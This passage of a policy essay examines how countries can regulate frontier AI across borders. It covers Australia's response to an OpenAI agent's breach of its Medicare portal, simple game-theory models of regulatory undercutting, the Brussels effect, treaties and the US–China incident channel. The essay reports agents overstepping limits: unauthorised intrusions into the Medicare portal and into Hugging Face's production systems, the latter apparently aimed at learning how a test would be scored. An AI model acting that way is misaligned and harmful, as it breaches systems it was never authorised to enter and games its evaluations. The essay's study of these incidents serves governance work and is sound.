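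OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of its own records for similar incidents, spending more than $500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. A foreign regulator could not have run that search because it didn't have the records or any right to demand them. California's frontier law wouldn't have helped much either, since developers report incidents to a Californian office and this breach probably wouldn't have counted as a reportable incident.

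Some of the delay was Australia's own fault. Its staff took more than a day to notice the email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. The portal was also an old system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected one. Domestic policy can fix faults like these. A country that secures its own computers lowers e in the model, even if it can't change other countries' laws.

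### What Australia could do about it

Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences". The most relevant offence was probably unauthorised access to restricted data, but it fits badly, as the Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't have criminal intent, so prosecutors would have to prove that the company had the required intention or knowledge. This is very difficult when the agent did something nobody had told it to do. In November the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

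Prosecuting OpenAI would have been just as hard if the company were based in Melbourne, because prosecutors would still have had to prove intent. But Australia could have ordered a Melbourne company to monitor its agents before anything happened.

A review by government agencies proposed a new "failure to prevent" offence to avoid the problem of intent. A company would commit the offence if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors could then focus on missing precautions. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but this recommendation only asks agencies to consider changing the law.

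The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government also announced mandatory safeguards for frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. The companies would have to maintain security throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated rules. A new regulator would enforce these duties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hasn't yet said which companies the law would cover, how fast they must report incidents or how large the penalties would be. The government plans to introduce the law in Parliament in 2027.

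The plan uses access to the Australian market to influence what companies do elsewhere. This could work on OpenAI, which has Australian customers and told the committee that it would welcome mandatory incident reporting. It would not affect a developer that sells nothing in Australia. A company that found the demands too expensive might leave such a small market, and its agents could still reach Australian websites.

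Checking compliance would be difficult too. The parliamentary committee first advised, in October, placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In its final report, the committee suggests that companies that train models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of national AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend partly on inspectors who work for other governments.

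The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information that a law required it to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently. This seems like a reasonable concession for hearing about incidents that Australia would otherwise miss, but it also reflects how weak Australia's position is when the company has all the evidence.

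Another option is to bring the developers to Australia. Australian cybersecurity agencies want frontier companies to train models there so that the government gains "access and influence", and the committee would make early access for security agencies a condition. OpenAI and Anthropic replied that training there would require changes to copyright law. The government says it won't weaken copyright to attract them, though it has considered other changes, such as a scheme to pay some creators. A country may therefore have to compete for AI companies in order to supervise them, and weaken other rules to do so. Revesz predicted that competition would shift from one rule to another in this way. If the safety rules stayed strict, the exchange could still benefit everyone except Australian authors.

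### The attack on Hugging Face

About three weeks after the Medicare breach, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how their test would be scored.

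The agents reached a production environment, the computers that run a company's live services, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. They had been taking a cybersecurity test, whereas the Medicare agent was only collecting data, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's AI agent couldn't find the data it wanted*. A law that required special precautions only for cybersecurity tests would not have covered the Medicare breach.

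In this case the developer and the victim were both American, so the US government had authority over both, but its response was limited. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. An FTC official confirmed later that month that the agency was investigating leading AI developers, but Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role. The White House accord at the end of September was voluntary.

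Australia has far less power over OpenAI than the US does, but it announced binding duties within seven weeks of making its breach public. The US government had all the authority it needed to create new duties and chose not to. This counts against the idea that borders are the main obstacle. The US may have held back because it has more to lose than Australia from slowing OpenAI down. Australia may also have acted faster out of embarrassment, since its own government was the victim.

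### Does the home country have reason enough to act?

A dangerous model usually threatens the country that built it as well as everyone else, so that country has a selfish reason to regulate. Foreigners can benefit as a result. OpenAI found Australia's Medicare breach while reviewing its agents' past behaviour, a review it began after the July attacks damaged an American company. Without that damage, Australia might never have heard about the breach.

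The two-country model supports this argument. If harm abroad is nine times the harm at home and the technology becomes ten times as dangerous everywhere, h is 10 and e is 90. Each country acting alone then chooses a standard of 1 − 0.3/10 = 0.97, while the best joint standard is 1 − 0.1/100 = 0.999. Each country's loss from acting alone falls from 0.42 to 0.04, because even a selfish government regulates something this dangerous quite strictly.

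However, the government has to know how dangerous the technology is. If h is really 10 but both governments believe it is 1, they will choose 0.7 and each will lose about 4.5, more than 100 times what they would lose if they knew the true value. For the worst risks, ignorance could therefore matter more than selfishness. A government that underestimates the danger to its own citizens will also do too little for foreigners, even if it cares about them.

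Governments don't act as if they accept experts' estimates of the risk from AI. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, who on average gave a 21.5% probability that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, a much lower bar. These estimates are subjective, and nobody knows how accurate they are. But a government that thought even a 2% chance was realistic would have a strong reason to regulate for its own citizens' sake.

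Self-interest gives the least protection against moderate harm that happens mostly abroad. The Medicare breach did almost no harm to the United States, so American politicians had little reason to prevent the next one. Self-interest gives better protection against a pandemic or a large-scale loss of control, which would threaten Americans too.

### How few laws would be enough?

The other reply is that very few countries need good laws, because very few train frontier models. The United States and China produced nearly nine in ten notable models released in 2024. In the example of ten countries, most of the careful ones would have no frontier developers, and two strict laws could remove most of the risk. California's law already covers many of the leading American developers.

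This is a good argument about numbers, but it means that the United States and China have a great deal of power over everyone else's safety. If either chooses a weak law, the other 190 or so countries can do little except regulate sales and secure their own computers. The two are also each other's main rivals in AI, which gives both a motive to relax their rules. An agreement should be easier with fewer governments, but these two may find it harder to trust each other than any other pair would.

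The argument also assumes that the ability to do serious damage stays with the companies that train frontier models, but open publication weakens that assumption. In September, Xiaomi's openly published model was about 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, a gap that may amount to only months. Two other open Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 45 and 44, just behind Xiaomi's, so several companies can already publish models at this level. However, the index measures general ability, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

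If published models lag nine months behind the leading companies' models, for example, strict laws in two countries could keep a dangerous new ability inside a few supervised companies for about that long. Other countries could use the time to repair their software and warn their banks. After that, someone could publish a model with the same ability, and nearly every government would need good laws, not just two. The two countries' laws could prevent this only if they also restricted publication.

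For some kinds of harm, the lag may not matter. Kwon told the Australian committee that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated" and that other people could use agents to do such things on purpose. If he is right, a model well behind the frontier might be able to do the same, and no law on frontier developers would prevent it.

A small group with a copy of a model would still have to rent or steal the large amount of computing power needed to run more than a thousand agents at once. Publishing a model therefore spreads the ability to break into a poorly protected website faster than the ability to launch an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face. Laws in a few countries will probably stay useful longest against the largest attacks, because the companies and data centres that could support such attacks are still fairly easy to find.

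## Ways to keep standards up across borders

A few strict laws might prevent the largest AI attacks, but the governments that would have to pass them are tempted to undercut each other and have little reason to prevent harm abroad. Most of the proposed remedies work better against one of these problems than the other.

| Remedy | Effect on undercutting | Effect on harm from abroad |
|---|---|---|
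| Strict conditions for selling in a large market | Weak rules elsewhere save firms less | Helps if firms sell the safer product everywhere |
| Laws that cover foreign developers | Moving abroad doesn't help a firm that still sells locally | Covers only AI that reaches the market |
| A minimum standard set by treaty | Stops it, if members comply | Helps if the standard is high enough |
| Accepting each other's tests | None, and it may let firms pick the easiest test | Spreads information about faults |
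| An agreement among a few allies | Stops it between members | Leaves outsiders free |
| Laws that wait for a rival to act | Removes the fear of acting alone | None until the rival acts |

### Using a large market

A government whose market has many rich customers can set strict conditions for selling there without anyone else's agreement. Firms may then find it cheaper to meet those conditions everywhere than to make two versions of a product.

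The political scientist David Vogel, in *Trading Up* (1995), used the term "California effect" for the way a large market's strict rules can raise standards elsewhere. California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers needed to keep selling there. In 1990 Congress raised the national limits to California's level and let California set still stricter ones. German carmakers already built cleaner cars for the American market, so they had less to fear from strict limits in Europe than their European rivals did. Firms that have already paid to meet a strict rule often want it applied to their competitors.

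Anu Bradford, a law professor, described the European version in 2012 and named it the Brussels effect. In her 2020 book of that name, she gives five conditions for it:

- The market is too large for firms to abandon.
- The government has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
- It prefers strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
- Firms can't cheaply make a separate version for that market.

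The last condition is the hardest for AI to meet. Suppose Europe required Larkfield, the imaginary developer, to retrain its model at a cost of $20 million, and keeping a separate European model would cost $30 million more than selling one model everywhere. Larkfield would sell the retrained model everywhere. If Europe required only a label on every chatbot, however, Larkfield could add the label just for Europeans at almost no cost.

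### How the forecast for AI has held up

In August 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the EU's planned AI Act would spread beyond the EU. They thought large American technology companies selling high-risk systems were particularly likely to follow the EU's rules in other markets too. They also expected other governments to copy parts of the law.

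Nobody can test the main prediction yet, because the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027. The evidence on whether other countries copy the EU is mixed. South Korea's law, like the EU's, singles out uses that greatly affect people's lives, but its computing threshold matches California's.

Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided European launches of their latest AI models, citing legal uncertainty. Apple's main set of AI features reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months later than in the United States. But Apple attributed that delay to the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models hadn't yet begun. These delays show that firms can treat Europe separately, but they are weak evidence of how firms will respond to the AI Act.

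Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. That looks more like a Brussels effect, although the code largely matched what the companies were already doing.

Developers can also easily write separate documents for each market. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. The effects of a safety test are harder to limit to one market, because a developer that fixes a fault after a test will probably want the fix in every copy of the model. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for rules that change a model than for rules that require documents about it.

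The effect also depends on the absence of strong counter-pressure from other governments, according to Lancieri and colleagues. The US applied such pressure in 2025 by threatening tariffs. A government can also keep a model out of foreign markets. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Europe can't use conditions on sales to influence a model if the US government won't let Europeans buy it.

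### Laws that cover foreign developers

The EU applies its AI rules directly to foreign firms, rather than relying only on their reluctance to make two versions of a product. Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign providers and users if people in the EU use the system's output.

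The rule on output covers outsourced work. Suppose a Spanish bank sends loan applications to a company in Brazil, whose AI system scores them and sends the scores back. The Act applies because the bank uses the output in the EU, even though nobody has sold an AI system there. Recital 22, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, says the rule is meant to prevent evasion of the Act and covers only output intended for use in the EU.

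Firms may still find ways around these laws. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, studied "avoision", or conduct that obeys the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by as much as 17%, which gives firms a reason to look for gaps.

| Route | How it works | What the firm hopes to avoid |
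|---|---|---|
| Human wrapper | Staff outside the EU read the AI's advice and make the decision that affects Europeans | The whole Act |
| Software wrapper | An ordinary program outside the EU merges several AI outputs and sends only its own result to Europe | The whole Act |
| Training abroad | The developer trains where European copyright law may not apply | Copyright duties |
| Research label | A firm calls commercial work research, and the results later leak into products | The whole Act, during development |
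| Small or scattered training | A developer copies a large model's abilities into a smaller one, or spreads training over many devices | The heaviest duties on general-purpose models |
| Narrow purpose | A provider lists few intended uses, so a customer that goes further becomes the legal provider | The provider's duties |

The paper has little evidence of AI firms using these routes. It derives them from the wording of the Act and from older industries. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that didn't legally count as modified.

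Some of the routes would probably fail. Google argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't cover face data that it processed on remote servers, but a court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken and uploaded the photos in Illinois. Copying a large model's abilities into a smaller one may not help either, because the AI Office can designate smaller models.

The human wrapper looks harder to stop. Yew and colleagues point out that people tend to rely too much on AI advice, so adding a human may not improve the decision. They suggest that the EU state explicitly that the Act still covers wrapped systems. But if the Act covered every foreign decision informed by AI, it would apply to a huge number of businesses that European regulators could never inspect.

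The bigger gap is in the rules for models that nobody offers in Europe. Suppose an OpenAI agent under test broke into a hospital's computers in Lyon, much as one broke into Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI wouldn't be selling the agent in France, and nobody there would be using its output in any ordinary sense. The duties on general-purpose models apply when the developer puts the model on the European market, so they generally don't cover a model that it uses only in-house. France could still prosecute the company for hacking, but it would probably face the same problem over intent as Australia.

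The EU could go further by requiring developers to take precautions with all their models, including those being tested, as a condition of selling any model in Europe. Australia's planned law moves in this direction. Such a rule would have more force in Europe because the market is larger, but it would still not cover developers with no customers there.

### A minimum standard by treaty

If a developer endangers a country where it sells nothing, only the law of the country where the developer operates can prevent the harm. A treaty can require each member to pass such a law while leaving members free to set stricter rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, expressly allows members to take stricter measures than it requires.

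In the model of two competing countries, each country chose a strictness of 0.7 when acting alone. A treaty setting a minimum of 0.9 would stop them from undercutting each other, and a country whose voters wanted 0.95 could still keep its stricter law. If AI does as much harm abroad as at home, the minimum should be 0.95 for both countries.

Governments could base a shared minimum standard on existing frameworks. CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, including American state bills, the EU's code and the promises developers made at Seoul. All nine require developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models and reduce those risks. A treaty containing these four duties would be fairly easy to agree on because leading developers already claim to follow them. For the same reason, it would improve little at first, but it would make the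 duties harder for members to repeal later.

Countries also have a reason to cheat. Suppose two countries agree on 0.95, but country A secretly enforces only 0.7. A gains about 0.03 a year and country B loses about 0.09. If B finds out after a year and also drops to 0.7, both are then 0.06 a year worse off than under the agreement, and A loses its gain within about six months. If B takes four years to find out, A has gained 0.125, which takes two years of retaliation to cancel. The threat of retaliation would do little to deter a government that thinks a four-year lead would settle the AI race for good.

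A treaty needs fast detection of violations, which is difficult for AI. As with labour rights, a strict law can hide weak enforcement. Inspectors can count chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. But nobody outside the building can easily tell whether the computers are training a model, testing one or serving customers. Companies want to protect trade secrets and governments want to protect military work, so both resist letting foreigners inside.

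A treaty could instead require evidence that is easier to check, such as how many staff the agency has, how many investigations it has opened and whether independent testers got access to each new model. A sudden drop in these figures would be a warning, though they don't prove that a model is safe.

### Shared tests and small groups

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own law but accepts another country's tests. This saves firms time and money, which makes strict rules easier to defend. If a firm needs a six-week test in each of three countries and can't run them at once, recognition cuts its testing from 18 weeks to six.

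Accepting each other's test results also removes the safeguard of repeated testing. Suppose two of the countries have testing bodies with an 80% chance of finding a dangerous fault, and the third has one with a 40% chance. If all three test the model independently, the chance that at least one finds the fault is about 98%. If each accepts the others' results, Larkfield can go to the weakest body and the chance falls to 40%. Countries could prevent this by agreeing on test methods, inspecting each other's laboratories and choosing the tester themselves.

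Relying on another country's safety checks has already failed in aviation. Regulators around the world relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. European officials then insisted on their own review before letting the plane fly again.

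There may not yet be a frontier AI safety test worth recognising across borders. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). For now, governments would do better to share test results and keep the right to run their own tests.

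A small group of like-minded countries could agree on much more than test results. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If members also had to meet a common safety standard, a country that undercut the others could lose its access to chips. In the two-country model, a country gains only 0.02 by undercutting a rival at 0.9, so the benefits of membership wouldn't have to be large to deter undercutting.

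But one careless country outside the group could still endanger everyone, and a group without China wouldn't remove the fear of China that makes American politicians reluctant to regulate. Denying China chips slows its developers down and perhaps buys time for safety work, but it also gives Beijing less reason to cooperate on safety. Mutual recognition is open to any country but doesn't by itself raise anyone's standards.

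### Laws that wait for a rival

A legislature that fears acting alone could pass a law now that takes effect only when named rivals pass an equivalent one. In the two-country model, country A might keep its strictness at 0.7 but enact a rise to 0.9 that applies only if B does the same. If B passes a matching law, both rise to 0.9 and each gains 0.02. A is no worse off if B never acts, and B can't gain by holding out, because A's standard stays at 0.7 until B joins.

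A law that takes effect only once another country passes a matching one solves the undercutting problem in theory. In practice, each government may wait for the other to act first, since drafting and passing a law takes political effort that is wasted if the other never responds. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that haven't. The effort was not completely wasted, because most nuclear powers stopped testing in the 1990s anyway.

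A law that takes effect only once enough countries have passed it is more likely to take effect if it requires fewer of them. If four rivals each have an independent 70% chance of passing the law, the chance that all four will is only 24%, while the chance that at least three will is 65%.

Legislators could also mistakenly delay duties that their country needs regardless of what others do. If A and B both have no rules while they wait, each is at −0.5 in the model, compared with −0.115 if both choose 0.7. A sensible law would immediately apply the rules that protect a country's own citizens and make only the extra strictness conditional. Ideally, the condition would also depend on enforcement, so that a rival couldn't trigger the law by passing one that it ignores.

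No major AI law appears to work this way. Anthropic's policy of pausing only when it has a significant lead is similar and has the same weakness if every developer waits for the others.

### The US–China dialogue

After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' official accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence" and the Chinese government doesn't. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

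The channel helps with spillovers, because a prompt warning helps the other country limit the damage. But it doesn't stop the two governments from undercutting each other's standards, since neither has promised to keep any safety rule.

The planned US-China channel for AI incidents also depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need a system requiring its major companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The US has no federal law requiring such reports, and its state laws cover only some incidents.

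Whether a case like the Medicare breach must be reported depends on the threshold. Triolo thinks that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger, which would cover such a case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and the Medicare breach would not have met that threshold.

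EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The next talks were due that month, but apparently neither government had published results by early December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

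### The institutes and Britain's G20 plan

National AI institutes have cooperated through an international network since November 2024. The network began with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU but not China, and its members have tested models together. According to CSIS, the American institute has testing agreements with five leading developers. But its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press.

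Britain wants to turn this technical work into common standards. In late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered other countries the British institute's expertise and said it would publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants governments to agree that humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should report risks and incidents, that independent experts should check them, and that AI should be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

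These aims would make reasonable minimum standards for a treaty, but so far they are only aims. Britain is asking other countries for independent checks that its own law doesn't guarantee. Burnham's "Manchester compact" would also need support from President Trump, who has shown no interest in international guardrails.

### Amodei's pacing proposal

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves AI models so that safety work could keep up. He was worried that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that more capable agents might repeat the attack on Hugging Face on a far larger scale. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

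1. Frontier companies give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, including China.

Treaties are fragile because compliance is hard to monitor. The evaluators would help, because they could see what a developer does inside its own data centres. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), and OpenAI has promised to do the same. But thezvi reports that the companies, which want to protect their intellectual property, aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised.

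An agreement between companies to limit their progress would deal with undercutting directly, but it may break competition law. Amodei accepts that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race. A slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead, which is a good reason for a legislature to set the limits.

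Amodei's second essay now also calls for federal legislation, with risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. It suggests a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new model to build the next one, and government power to block training or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones can't. Congress could largely avoid burdening small companies by covering only developers above a size threshold, as California does.

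Coordination with China is the least developed part of the plan. Amodei welcomed the incident channel but wants the US to keep its controls on chip exports, so he is asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow its AI development. He argues that a secure lead lets American companies be cautious. That lead would also give China a reason to suspect that a joint slowdown was meant to preserve it.

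UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that by early December Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller research projects continued. OpenAI's leaders had proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. No legislature had made the pause or the limits binding, so a rival that ignored the proposals would gain six weeks on Anthropic and face no penalty.
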